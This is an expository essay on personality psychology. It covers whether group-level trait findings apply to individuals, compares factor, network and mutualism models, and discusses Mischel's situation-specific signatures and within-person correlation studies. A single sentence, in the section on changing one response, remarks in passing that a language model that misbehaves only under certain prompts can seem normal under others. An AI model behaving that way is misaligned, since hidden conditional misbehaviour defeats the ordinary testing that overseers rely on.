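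The two men also disagree about the therapy trials. Lundh considers the 42% response rate a finding about individuals. Lamiell (2025), in *Commentary on Lundh’s (2025) Review of Psychology’s Misuse of Statistics*, replies that a percentage gives the size of a subgroup, so it is still a fact about a population. He prefers James Grice's method of stating in advance what each participant should do if the hypothesis is true, then checking the participants one by one. Grice found that results varied widely between people. But the studies he reanalysed compared separate groups, so each participant experienced only one condition. A participant who behaved as predicted might have done the same in the other condition, and checking participants one by one can't rule this out.

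Lundh and Lamiell disagree less in practice than their argument suggests. Lundh agrees that we can't learn from the trials whether a particular patient will benefit. He objected that Lamiell's reasoning would leave clinicians free to try anything, even exorcism. Lamiell replied that he opposes rules that dictate treatment based on trials, not recommendations guided by them. They still disagree, partly about probability. Even if 85% of patients improve on penicillin, Lamiell says, a doctor can't claim to know that the next patient has an 85% chance of improving. Lundh cites philosophers, including David Lewis, who hold that our confidence about a single case should follow the general rate. That seems reasonable for a patient about whom we know nothing else, whether or not the 85% corresponds to anything inside the patient.

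Some of the confusion comes from the word "nomothetic", which psychologists usually contrast with "idiographic". For the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, who coined both terms, nomothetic sciences looked for general laws and idiographic ones studied particular events. Psychologists later used "nomothetic" for research on populations, as well as for laws that hold for every person. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, propose asking two separate questions instead: whether a study is about persons or populations, and how far it generalises. Applied to honesty and kindness, their scheme might look like this:

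| | No generalisation | Within the same person or population | To other persons or populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Anna's two traits rose and fell together in March | They usually do so in Anna | They do so in everyone |
| Populations | The traits go together across all staff in one office | They go together across a country, judging by a sample | They go together across people in many countries |

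A larger or more varied sample can support a claim further to the right in the bottom row, but not, by itself, a claim in the top row. Phan and colleagues add 25 more detailed criteria meant to make researchers state such choices openly.

### Applying a group finding to one person

Suppose we have a group finding that honesty and kindness go together, and we want to use it to predict what Anna will do.

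To rely on conditional equivalence, we need to know Anna's own averages and have evidence that people like her vary around their averages in the same way, and that this pattern isn't changing. We could then predict that Anna will be less kind than usual on a day when she is less honest than usual, but not how a course in bluffing would affect her.

We would want the experiment for that. Anna would have to resemble the people who took part, and the course would have to affect people like her in much the same way. Otherwise the average effect is only a reasonable first guess, and she may well respond in the opposite direction. If an influence wears off quickly, we can test it on Anna herself by exposing her to it on randomly chosen days. This doesn't work for a skill such as bluffing, because once she learns it, she has no later days without it for comparison.

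A formal theory has to be precise enough to simulate, and it should already have passed tests against data on both groups and individuals. It also needs Anna's own values as inputs. In Borsboom and Haslbeck's panic simulation, the first person started with a value of .812 for the belief that arousal is dangerous and .119 for confidence in coping without escape, and had three panic attacks in two days. With the same equations but other starting values, about 80% of the simulated people did not have panic disorder.

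## Whether a trait factor is a cause inside a person or a summary of a population

In the panic simulation, each simulated person has a number for the belief that arousal is dangerous, and changing that number changes what the person goes on to do. Psychologists disagree about whether a trait such as agreeableness is also a cause inside a person. If it is, a factor analysis of many people's ratings has found something that influences Anna's own behavior; otherwise, the factor may describe only how she differs from her colleagues.

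### Traits as causes in each person

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed one of the best-known Big Five questionnaires, hold that traits are causes. In their five-factor theory, every person has basic tendencies, which include the five traits and have a biological basis. These tendencies combine with experience to produce characteristic adaptations, such as habits, attitudes, skills and relationships, through which the traits affect behaviour. A very extraverted person might join a choir in one town and a football club in another. In the original theory, upbringing and circumstances affect the adaptations but not the traits. A course in bluffing would therefore give Anna a new skill without changing her traits, so we would have no particular reason to expect her to become less kind.

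The five-factor theory leaves open how a basic tendency works, but Colin DeYoung's cybernetic Big Five theory proposes a mechanism. Cybernetics is the study of systems that use feedback to pursue goals, as a thermostat does when it compares the room's temperature with its setting and turns on the heating. For DeYoung, people also pursue goals, compare the results with what they wanted, and adjust. Everyone has the same basic mechanisms, but their settings differ. Extraversion reflects how strongly someone responds to possible rewards, neuroticism how strongly they respond to threat and uncertainty, and agreeableness how readily they fit their own goals to those of others. Strictly speaking, a trait describes a stable pattern that these settings cause.

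This version of the realist view is easier to test. If a drug made one person more sensitive to reward, we would expect that person to become more talkative, assertive and enthusiastic.

### Factors as sources of differences between people

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that data on differences between people can't establish causes inside any one of them. They regard latent variables (unobserved variables such as factors) as real, since an estimate of someone's intelligence can be wrong only if there is something to be wrong about. But they think a latent variable may be a property of a population that none of its members has.

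Suppose that, according to a model of an intelligence test, people at John's level have a .70 probability of answering "2 + 2" correctly. This could mean that John would get it right 70% of the time if he could take the test repeatedly with his memory wiped in between. It could also mean that 70% of people at his level always get it right and 30% never do. Testing everyone once would give the same data either way. Psychologists who apply the model to John as an individual are adding an assumption that the rest of the model doesn't imply.

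They also asked where intelligence would enter the process of answering a question. Einstein has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence is not a further step. Two equally intelligent people might also fail the same question for different reasons, one because he loses track of a series of patterns and the other because he has trouble imagining rotated shapes. Agreeableness could work in the same way. Anna may be patient because she rarely notices rudeness, while a colleague with the same score notices it and chooses not to react.

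Borsboom and colleagues point out that height differs from intelligence. If we put Einstein in platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. We know that height has the same effect within and between people because we can change one person's height and see what happens, but nobody had shown this for intelligence.

Daniel Cervone, a personality psychologist, reached a similar view by a different route. He argues that explanations of someone's behaviour should start from their "personality architecture", the mental structures and processes they actually have. These include lasting knowledge, such as beliefs about oneself, and appraisals, which are judgements about what a particular situation means for oneself. A man who thinks he is a poor speaker may judge a meeting to be threatening and keep quiet, but talk freely at dinner. A factor such as extraversion describes how he compares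 with other people, but it is not one of the structures or processes that produce his silence. Mischel and Shoda's cognitive-affective system is another theory of this kind.

None of this refutes DeYoung, since the mechanisms he proposes may well exist. But the Big Five would look the same across people whether patience had one source in everyone or a dozen different ones, so the evidence for his mechanisms has to come from something other than correlations across people.

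### Borsboom's three cases

Borsboom and colleagues describe three ways in which a factor found across people might relate to an individual.

A factor is *locally homogeneous* if the same structure describes differences between people and changes within each person. Arousal may be an example. When Anna is more aroused than Ben, she may differ from him in the same way that she differs from herself on a calmer day. If so, we could use data on many people to test a theory about what happens within each of them.

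A factor is *locally heterogeneous* if it appears clearly across people but the structure within each person differs from one individual to another. In some people, sadness, anxiety and irritability may rise and fall together, so their distress varies along a single dimension, while in others these feelings may change separately. A survey of the whole group could still yield a single distress factor. Psychologists have debated whether positive and negative feelings towards something are opposite ends of one scale or two separate responses. Borsboom and colleagues point out that both sides assume one answer for everybody, when the answer may depend on the person.

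A factor is *locally irrelevant* if people differ on it but hardly vary on it over time. If Anna's agreeableness never changed, the small changes in her ratings would be mostly measurement error and would show no factor. Borsboom and colleagues expected this of any trait as stable as the Big Five are supposed to be, although they noted that repeated measurements of individuals seemed to contradict it. They concluded that a locally irrelevant factor doesn't explain anyone's behaviour. In the standard model, a person's position on the factor is constant, so it can't vary together with anything.

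That conclusion seems premature. If nobody has touched a thermostat for a year, its setting has not correlated with the room's temperature in that time, but it is still the reason the room is at 18 degrees. Anna's agreeableness could be like that setting. We could not detect its effect from her diary, and would have to change her agreeableness to see it. Borsboom and colleagues could reply that we know what it means to turn a thermostat, but not what it means to change a variable defined only by differences between people. For them, "if Einstein had been less intelligent" means "if we had tested someone less intelligent instead of Einstein".

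### Weinberger's argument and Borsboom's answer

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger stated the opposite conclusion in the title of a 2015 article, *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause*. He relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if setting the first to a different value would change the second. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

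1. Suppose that differences in general intelligence cause differences in test scores across a population.
2. A variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some part of it.
3. If we keep dividing the population, we arrive at individuals, so there must be at least one person whose scores would change if we changed that person's intelligence.

Smoking fits this argument well. We can't set someone's smoking to a different value without making that person start or stop.

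Borsboom replied that a position on a factor is unlike smoking because it is relative. If John has a score of 1 on general intelligence, in the usual units, this means only that he is above 84% of the population. We could lower his score to 0 by making him less intelligent. But we could also leave him alone and raise everyone else's average by one standard deviation:

John's new score = (1 − 1) / 1 = 0

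If we also express his test results relative to other people's, they would fall as the model requires, but he would still answer the same 40 questions correctly. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would have lost it if he had ridden more slowly or if someone else had ridden faster. So Borsboom thinks a factor can cause differences between people without being a cause inside John.

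Borsboom also rejects the third step, because the smallest unit in such a model may be a group of people rather than a person. This matters if the group's members can be replaced, because its average can then change without any person changing. If the members must stay the same, their average can change only if at least one of them does, and Weinberger's step holds.

Suppose Anna's firm replaces half the staff with people who are more honest and kinder. Her rank falls on both traits, so on Borsboom's reading we have intervened on her honesty, and her relative kindness has fallen as expected. But she behaves exactly as before. His reading is consistent, but it can't help us predict what would happen if Anna herself became less honest. Borsboom concedes much of this. He doesn't find his reading "desirable, plausible, or sensible", and he accepts that some research, for example on the effect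 of antidepressants on depression, hardly makes sense if it is only about differences between people.

Weinberger's argument, however, establishes less than the five-factor theory needs. It requires that changing the trait would alter behaviour in at least one person, but not that the process or the size of the effect is the same in everyone. Borsboom takes Weinberger's view to allow only the locally homogeneous case, but a stable setting that nobody has ever changed would also seem to satisfy the argument, as long as changing it would alter behaviour.

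Weinberger and Borsboom still disagreed at a University of Groningen workshop in 2017. Weinberger argued that Borsboom's reply could not by itself save the distinction between the two kinds of cause, and proposed other distinctions to replace it. Borsboom argued that knowing the effects of differences between people doesn't reduce to knowing the processes within them. Borsboom and Haslbeck have since taken a position that leaves room for both points. If genetic differences cause differences in intelligence, some process in each person must connect the genes to the test answers. But the theory is the same whether that process works through the volume of the brain, the plasticity of its connections or many routes at once. On this view, a factor is evidence that some process happens inside people, but it doesn't show which process.

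### A general factor without a common cause

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) showed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that a general factor can also arise without a single cause, such as a setting or a level of intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists usually explain this by general intelligence. The alternative, mutualism, is that growth in one ability leads to growth in others. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and learns more words by reading.

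The model uses an equation that ecologists developed for interacting species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is a child's level on ability *i*, and the left side is the rate at which it grows. The number *aᵢ* sets the speed of growth, and *Kᵢ* is the level the ability would reach without help. The first term on the right shrinks to zero as the ability approaches that level. The second term adds the help from every other ability *j*, with *Mᵢⱼ* for how much ability *j* supports ability *i*. Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when:

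xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. For example, if vocabulary and reading support each other with a weight of .2, a child with a limit of 6 for both reaches 7.5 in both, because 6 + .2 × 7.5 = 7.5. A second child has the same limit for reading but a limit of 8.4 for vocabulary. Her vocabulary reaches 10, because 8.4 + .2 × 8 = 10, and her reading reaches 8, because 6 + .2 × 10 = 8. She reads better than the first child only because her limit for vocabulary is higher.

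If we repeat this for many children and many abilities, every ability will correlate positively with every other, even if the limits are unrelated. A factor analysis will then find a general factor. A real process in each child produced it, but no child has a general ability that caused the others.

Traits might work similarly. Cramer and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the Big Five could come from networks of feelings, thoughts and behaviours that affect one another directly. People who like company go to more parties, for instance, which may make them like company more. Anna's candour may earn her colleagues' trust, which makes it easier for her to be kind to them, and their goodwill may give her less reason to lie.

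Whether mutualism is true of intelligence is still open. If it is, the general factor should become stronger during childhood, as the abilities have more time to strengthen one another. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor became only slightly stronger up to the age of about 10, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in how many tests each age group took. The study therefore failed to confirm mutualism, though it had important limitations. Genetic data offer another test. If general intelligence is a single cause, genes that affect several abilities should do so through it, whereas if it is only an aggregate, they can affect each ability separately. *Evidence that Phenotypic is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) used four large genetic samples and found support for both descriptions.

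### What happens when one behaviour is forced to change

To compare the theories, we can return to the four ratings of honest, fair, kind and patient, with a correlation of .3 between every pair. At least three different arrangements would produce these correlations:

- **A common cause.** Each person has one setting for good character and, like the single factor in the earlier example, it has a loading of about .55 on all four behaviours.
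- **A network.** The four behaviours support one another with a weight of about .11 for each pair, and their limits are unrelated. Solving the equation above for many people again gives correlations of about .3.
- **Separate influences.** There are six unrelated influences, one for each pair of behaviours. For example, strict teachers might affect only honesty and fairness. Each influence accounts for 30% of the variance in its two behaviours. Any two behaviours have exactly one influence in common, so they have a correlation of .3.

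A single factor fits all three arrangements perfectly, though in the third nothing affects all four behaviours and the factor is only a summary. If the settings, limits and influences are all normally distributed, the standardised scores also have the same distribution in each arrangement. Testing people once could not show us which arrangement had produced the data, however many people we tested. We would have to change something in the arrangement to find out. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, make the general point that a poor fit can count against a common cause but a good fit can't confirm one, because other causal structures always fit equally well.

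Suppose Anna's employer forces her to be less honest by one point and keeps her there, without doing anything else to her.

If the four behaviours have a common cause, the employer's change to her honesty won't affect her fairness, kindness or patience, because it doesn't change that cause. But if something lowers the level of the common cause enough to reduce her honesty by one point, the other three will each fall by one point too, because all four have the same loading.

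In the network, the drop in honesty spreads to the other three behaviours. Each loses .11 of a point of support from honesty, then slightly more because the other two have also fallen, and settles about .14 of a point lower. If the employer relents, all four return to their old levels, because their limits haven't changed. The weights can also differ by direction. If honesty supports kindness but kindness supports none of the other three behaviours, making Anna less honest will make her less kind, but not the other way round.

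If we know only that the factor summarises the correlations, we can't predict how changing one behaviour will affect the others. The others would stay the same if the correlations came from six separate influences, but they would fall if the correlations came from the network, and the factor summarises the correlations in both cases. Some psychologists, such as Jonas and Markon, recommend treating factors as convenient summaries precisely to avoid claims about causes, but then we can't use a factor to make this kind of prediction.

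Anna's kindness will fall by zero, .14 or one point, depending on what connects the behaviours and how we bring about the change. Using the correlation itself to predict a fall of .3 of a point would be wrong in all three arrangements.

Van Bork and colleagues prefer to treat a factor as a cause when there is good reason to suspect one, partly because most researchers want to explain correlations and not just summarise them. Wanting an explanation is a reason to state the causal hypothesis clearly, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true.

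Testing it is hard because an intervention rarely changes only one thing. Van Bork and colleagues give the example of getting someone drunk before an intelligence test. If the scores fall, alcohol may have lowered the person's intelligence or affected performance on each task directly. At the University of Groningen workshop, Markus Eronen raised the same difficulty for psychological states, asking how anyone could intervene on just one of them. If Anna comes back from the bluffing course less kind, someone who believes in common causes can say that the course changed her character, while someone who believes in networks can say that becoming less honest made her less kind.

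The two explanations do lead to different expectations if we can measure more behaviours repeatedly. A change in a common cause should affect all the behaviours in proportion to their loadings. In a network, a change that starts with honesty should affect the behaviours most closely linked to it first and most, and a change that starts with a different behaviour should produce a different pattern. Laura Bringmann, another speaker at the workshop, called the choice between common causes and networks "a needless dichotomy". People may have both a few general settings and many direct links between behaviours.

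## Stable patterns of response to situations as an alternative to traits

The common-cause and network explanations leave out Anna's situation. In both, she has the same level of honesty whether she is talking to a supplier or a new recruit. The psychologist Walter Mischel thought this kind of assumption had misled personality research for decades.

### Mischel's challenge

Mischel (2009) recalled reading study after study in which personality tests had failed to predict what people would do in particular situations. The researchers blamed their tests or their own efforts, but nobody questioned the theory behind the tests. Mischel then ran into the same problem when he helped select the first Peace Corps volunteers. In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel (1968) argued that behaviour varies too much between situations for broad traits to explain it, and that psychologists should study what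 situations mean to the people in them.

One of the best-known examples is Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, which used daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at table and how often he played alone. If extraversion were a broad trait, the boys who were most outgoing in one situation should also have been the most outgoing in the others. But the average correlation between situations was only about .14. Mischel (2004) writes in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that this result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to switch to social psychology.

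Many psychologists read Mischel's book as an attack on the whole idea of personality. The usual reply was that one occasion is a poor measure of a trait, just as one exam question is a poor measure of what someone knows about history, so researchers should average over many situations. If any two situations have a correlation of *r*, then averages over two separate sets of *n* similar situations have a correlation of:

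nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With Newcomb's .14 and 21 situations, this comes to .77. The boys' averages could therefore differ reliably even though a boy's behaviour in one situation hardly predicted his behaviour in another. Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found something similar for feelings. In reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions, single responses were rarely very consistent, but average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

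In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) accepted that people differ in their average behavior, but they objected to treating the remaining variation as error. They compared this to studying only the climate, since we can know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles without understanding what produces the weather in either city.

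### From a situation to a behaviour

Mischel and Shoda proposed that what stays the same in a person is how they process situations. Their cognitive-affective processing system has five types of unit:

- encodings, the categories a person applies to people and events, such as "teasing" or "accident"
- expectancies and beliefs, such as the belief that ignoring an insult invites another
- affects, which are feelings and bodily reactions
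- goals and values
- competencies and self-regulatory plans, which are the things a person is able to do and their strategies for doing them

One of their examples is a teenager in a cafeteria queue who gets milk spilled on him and encodes this as teasing. We can call him Leo and suppose that the encoding makes him angry. His anger makes him look for signs of mockery, and seeing someone grin makes him surer that he was teased. He expects more teasing if he does nothing, and he doesn't want to look weak. All this activates a plan he has used before, and he insults the boy who spilled the milk. Max, who is next in the queue, would have encoded the spill as an accident and reached for a napkin. But Max thinks adults pick on him, and he insults them when they tell him off.

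People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected. Different situations activate different units, but the connections stay much the same unless the person changes, for example by learning something new.

Suppose Leo insults someone on 6 in 10 occasions when a peer provokes him, but never when an adult warns him, and Max does the reverse. If both boys meet the two situations equally often, each is aggressive on 3 occasions in 10. We could give them the same score for aggression, but we would have to know the situation to predict what either would do. Mischel and Shoda call a stable pattern of this kind an if-then signature. Leo's is that if a peer provokes him, he is likely to insult someone, but if an adult warns him, he won't.

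They used a computer simulation to show that such a system can produce signatures. The 100 simulated people had different connections between their units, and each went through 15 situations. Their patterns of behaviour across the situations were stable, with an average correlation of .66, though this number depends on how much randomness they put in. The simulated people also had lasting differences in their average level of the behaviour, even though, as with mutualism, the model contained no unit for a general tendency.

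### The summer-camp study

The main evidence that real people have signatures comes from a study that Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published in 1994. It took place at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Observers recorded each child's behaviour for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as woodworking or meals. But peers can tease a child in either place, and the teasing may matter more than the woodwork. So the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted when they added a condition such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions mostly differed in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers chose five situations:

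- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult punished the child with time out from the group's activity
- a peer approached the child in a friendly way
- an adult praised the child

For each situation, they measured how often each child behaved in a certain way, such as being verbally aggressive, relative to the other children. A score of 0 meant the child was average for that situation, and a score of 1 meant one standard deviation above average. They then split each child's encounters into two samples and made a profile of five scores from each. The correlation between a child's two profiles, called profile stability, is high if the child was unusually aggressive in the same situations in both samples.

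One child, number 9, scored above 2 for verbal aggression after a warning from an adult, but below 0 when a peer made a friendly approach. Another, number 28, was most aggressive when a peer made a friendly approach and not especially aggressive after a warning. Their profile stabilities were .89 and .49. The averages across all the children were:

| Behaviour | All five situations | The three unpleasant situations |
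|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |

The researchers couldn't calculate the missing figure because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after praise from an adult.

The results are clearest for verbal aggression and compliance, and much weaker for prosocial talk, which is the closest of these behaviours to kindness. The evidence is also stronger for the group than for any one child. With only five situations, a child's profile stability has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and even child number 9 only just passes.

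### Whether the stability is real

The researchers scored each child against the average for each situation, so a child who behaved like the average child would score 0 in all five. This removed the pattern that most children share, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised. If the researchers had compared how often a child was aggressive in each situation, the child's two profiles would have looked alike even if the child reacted exactly like everyone else. A child's general level of aggression doesn't produce the correlation, because adding the same amount to all five scores leaves it unchanged.

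Another objection is that a profile consists of differences between scores, and differences are often unreliable. If two scores have equal variance and a reliability of ρ (their correlation with a repeat of the same measurement), and they correlate with each other at *r*, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If two scores each have a reliability of .8 and correlate at .6, their difference has a reliability of only .5. If the correlation is as low as Newcomb's .14, the reliability of the difference is .77. The low consistency that embarrassed trait psychologists therefore makes signatures easier to measure. Random error also tends to pull profile stability towards zero, so it can't explain an average of .47. It could explain the low figures for whining and prosocial talk, but we can't tell whether the children had no stable pattern or the observers measured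 it poorly.

Mischel and Shoda then argued that if aggression were just a general trait plus random error, the average profile stability would be zero. That isn't quite right if aggression is measured more reliably in some situations than in others. Suppose a child's true level of aggression is 2 standard deviations above average in every situation. Error spreads out the observed scores, so the child's standardised score will on average be 2 × √ρ, where ρ is the reliability in that situation. This is 1.8 if the reliability is .81 and 1.2 if it is .36. The same difference would appear in both samples, so the child would seem to have a signature.

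This effect could have produced some of the average stability. But it can't put a child's expected score above average in one situation and below average in another, which was the pattern for child 9.

### Later evidence on signatures

Few researchers have the money or time to watch children for 167 hours each, and Mischel wrote in 2004 that direct studies of this question had been scarce. He nevertheless believed that signatures were typical.

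Part of his evidence came from a study of 63 students at Carleton College, in which researchers repeatedly observed how conscientious the students were in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent did not behave more consistently across situations than the others, contrary to what Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen had suggested in 1974. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, they found that these students had an average profile stability of nearly .5, while for the others it was close to zero. Students may have considered themselves consistent because they behaved the same way each time they were in the library, even if they behaved differently in the dormitory. The result also suggests that many people don't have a stable signature for conscientiousness.

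*Idiographic Traits* likewise found that people have their own personality structures, which are sensitive to situations, but that these structures are consistent over time for only some people. In *Predicting Personality Coherence across Personality Trait Categories*, McKenna, Caldwell and Cervone (2019) grouped situations separately for each participant, according to that person's beliefs about themselves and their circumstances. Participants reported behaving consistently within each group of situations. This was a conference poster based on self-reports, so participants may have described their beliefs about themselves more than their actual behavior.

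### Whole trait theory

William Fleeson tried to reconcile traits with variable behaviour in his whole trait theory, which defines a trait as a distribution of personality states. A personality state is how a person behaves, thinks and feels at a particular moment. Wundrack, Prager and colleagues (2018), in *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, give the example of a researcher who is talkative in lectures, quiet in team meetings and coy at conferences. A plot of how often she was at each level of extraversion would be centred on her trait level, and its width would show how much she varies.

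Fleeson tested this in three studies published in 2001. People rated their current behaviour on Big Five scales several times a day for two to three weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable, correlating at around .9 between separate halves of the records.

Mischel was right that one moment is a poor guide to another, but so were his critics when they said that averages are stable. Both results follow from the formula for averages. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for Big Five states, so two single reports should correlate about that strongly across people. Averages of 35 reports each should then correlate at .88 to .95.

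People also seem to differ in how variable they are, though this is harder to measure. Someone whose average is close to the top of a scale has little room to vary, and some people choose extreme answers whatever the question. Wundrack and colleagues describe work by Baird and others in which correcting for people's averages removed several links between variability and poor well-being. Deng and colleagues corrected for both problems and still found that variability in people's moods helped predict whether they would stop smoking.

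According to *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well-being*, researchers generally agree that trait questionnaires match averaged states closely, but they still debate what the averages capture. A distribution of states also doesn't show when each state occurs. Leo and Max are each aggressive on 3 occasions in 10, so they have the same distribution of aggression. To tell them apart, we would have to record the situations as well.

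Bauditz and colleagues ran two studies of how people's states vary with their perceptions of a situation. In the first, 189 people took part in six weekly online discussions with a standard format, so they all met much the same situations. In the second, 1,596 people reported from their daily lives whom they were with, where they were and what they were doing. In both studies, people's states varied with how they perceived the situation. Since the online situations were so similar, the researchers attribute much of this to interpretation, as Mischel and Shoda would have expected. In daily life, some of these links between perceptions and states weakened, strengthened or reversed depending on the company, place or activity. But participants rated both the situation and themselves, and a bad mood could affect both ratings. In earlier research, accounting for mood had weakened or removed several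 such links.

### Changing one response

If personality consists partly of if-then signatures, a change can be confined to one kind of situation. Anna's course might teach her to bluff in negotiations but leave her as candid and kind with new recruits as before. Her average honesty would fall, but the recruits wouldn't notice. Similarly, a language model that misbehaves only under certain prompts can seem normal under others.

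The change may also spread, because the units are connected. Mischel points out that activating one part of the system affects others and may change them. If Anna learns only a technique, she may use it only in negotiations. But if the course persuades her that most people lie to get what they want, she may also start to doubt her colleagues and become less candid and less patient with them. To predict how far a change will spread, we would need to know what changed in her and which situations activate it.

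Mischel and Shoda make a similar point about therapy. They describe men who are very sensitive to rejection and become coercive or violent when they think a partner doesn't love them. The same men can be unusually tender and attentive to someone who has not yet committed to them, or who is about to leave. Because such a man can already be kind in some situations, trying to make him kinder in general might achieve little. If therapy suppresses his reaction to one trigger but he still expects rejection, a similar trigger can set off the same reaction.

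A person's average can also change because their situations have changed. Wright, one of the camp researchers, and his colleagues later separated changes in children's social experiences from changes in how they reacted to those experiences, and found that opposite patterns of change could lead to similar changes overall. For example, suppose two children are each teased 10 times a week and respond aggressively 40% of the time, or 4 times a week. Later, one is teased only 5 times a week but responds aggressively 60% of the time, while the other is teased 15 times but responds aggressively only 20% of the time. Both now respond aggressively 3 times a week, though the first child has become more likely to respond aggressively when teased and the second less likely.

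The mix of situations can also affect a within-person correlation. If Anna is candid and patient with recruits but evasive and curt with suppliers, her honesty and kindness will rise and fall together in her diary. This could happen even if the two traits are unrelated when she is with either group. In that case, the correlation would disappear in a month when she met no suppliers.

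## How well group correlations match those of individuals

If Anna's correlation can disappear in a month without suppliers, a correlation across her colleagues may be a poor guide to it. How poor depends on how much people's own correlations differ, which we can learn only by measuring many people many times. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, used six existing datasets of this kind from the United States and the Netherlands. The data covered moods, psychiatric symptoms and, in one case, heartbeats, but not honesty or kindness. Five of the six datasets came from clinical research.

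### Using the same reports twice

In the first sample, 78 people answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Forty-three had an anxiety disorder or major depression, and 35 were healthy. They moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how strongly they had felt depressed, worried and so on over the past few hours. Each person sent in 130 reports on average.

Fisher and colleagues first calculated the correlation between two feelings within each person's reports, which gave 78 correlations, one per person. They then picked 78 reports at random from each person. The first report picked from each person went into one cross-section, the second into another, and so on. Each cross-section resembles a survey that 78 people answer once, and each gave one correlation across people. Every report they picked was therefore used twice, once in that person's own correlation and once in a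 cross-section.

The other samples were:

- 69 people whose heart rate was recorded during a sleep study, about 925 times each
- 83 people with personality disorders, who reported their feelings once a day for about three months
- 63 people with depression and 64 people in a trial of mindfulness therapy, who reported up to ten times a day for six days before treatment
- 535 Dutch volunteers, who reported three times a day for a month

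The two levels were less well matched in the Dutch sample, because the within-person correlations came from all 535 volunteers but the cross-sections came from the 58 who had filled in at least 85 reports. Those 58 were unusually diligent and may differ from the rest in other ways.

Moods also carry over from one report to the next. Fisher and colleagues therefore repeated the within-person analysis after removing this carry-over with a regression for each person:

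yₜ = β₁yₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If *y* is depressed mood and *x* is loss of pleasure, *eₜ* is the part of current depressed mood that the previous report doesn't predict. They did the same for loss of pleasure and correlated the two unpredicted parts. A bad week in which both feelings stay high raises the ordinary correlation, but this correlation depends on whether an unexpected rise in one comes with an unexpected rise in the other.

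### The correlations at the two levels

The table gives the average correlation at each level, before removing carry-over. The standard deviations in brackets show how much the correlations varied between people in the middle column and between cross-sections in the last column.

| Pair of measures | Within one person | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 (.23) | .75 (.07) |
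| Depressed mood and worry | .40 (.22) | .71 (.08) |
| Fear and avoiding activities | .23 (.23) | .46 (.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −.35 (.22) | −.39 (.08) |
| Positive and negative feelings, personality disorders | .05 (.23) | .01 (.09) |
| Positive and negative feelings, depression | −.33 (.28) | −.26 (.07) |
| Positive and negative feelings, mindfulness trial | −.58 (.21) | −.50 (.09) |
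| High-arousal feelings, Dutch volunteers | −.39 (.22) | −.43 (.08) |
| Low-arousal feelings, Dutch volunteers | −.46 (.21) | −.66 (.07) |

For the three pairs of symptoms, the correlation across people was far higher than the average correlation within one person. Someone relying on the correlations across people would expect depressed mood and loss of pleasure to go together much more closely in a patient's daily life than they usually do. Removing carry-over widened the gap by lowering the average within-person correlation from .47 to .41.

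Therapists treat phobias by having patients repeatedly face what they fear, on the assumption that less avoidance leads to less fear. Fisher and colleagues found that fear and avoidance were unrelated in some people, and Lundh points out that the correlation was negative in a few. Fisher and colleagues want researchers to test whether people with no correlation fail to respond to the treatment. They need to test this because a correlation between fear and avoidance in the same few hours doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately avoids less. A patient might avoid lifts so consistently that their fear and avoidance never vary together, and still lose the fear by riding in one.

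They also question the argument that depression and generalised anxiety belong in the same class of disorders, which rests partly on the strong correlation between depressed mood and worry across people. Within individuals, this correlation ranged from −.11 to .89. But the correlation across people is relevant evidence if the class is meant to show which disorders tend to occur in the same people. The individual correlations matter more for deciding whether a particular patient's worry and low mood rise and fall together.

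Fisher and colleagues also compared average scores, and found them statistically equivalent at the two levels for 14 of 15 variables. This is weak evidence about ergodicity, because if everyone reports every day, the average of the daily averages and the average of the personal averages both equal the average of all the reports, however much people differ. If Anna scores 4 every day and Ben scores 2, both calculations give 3. The results can differ only if the two calculations use different reports or weight them differently.

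### What the spread across groups measures

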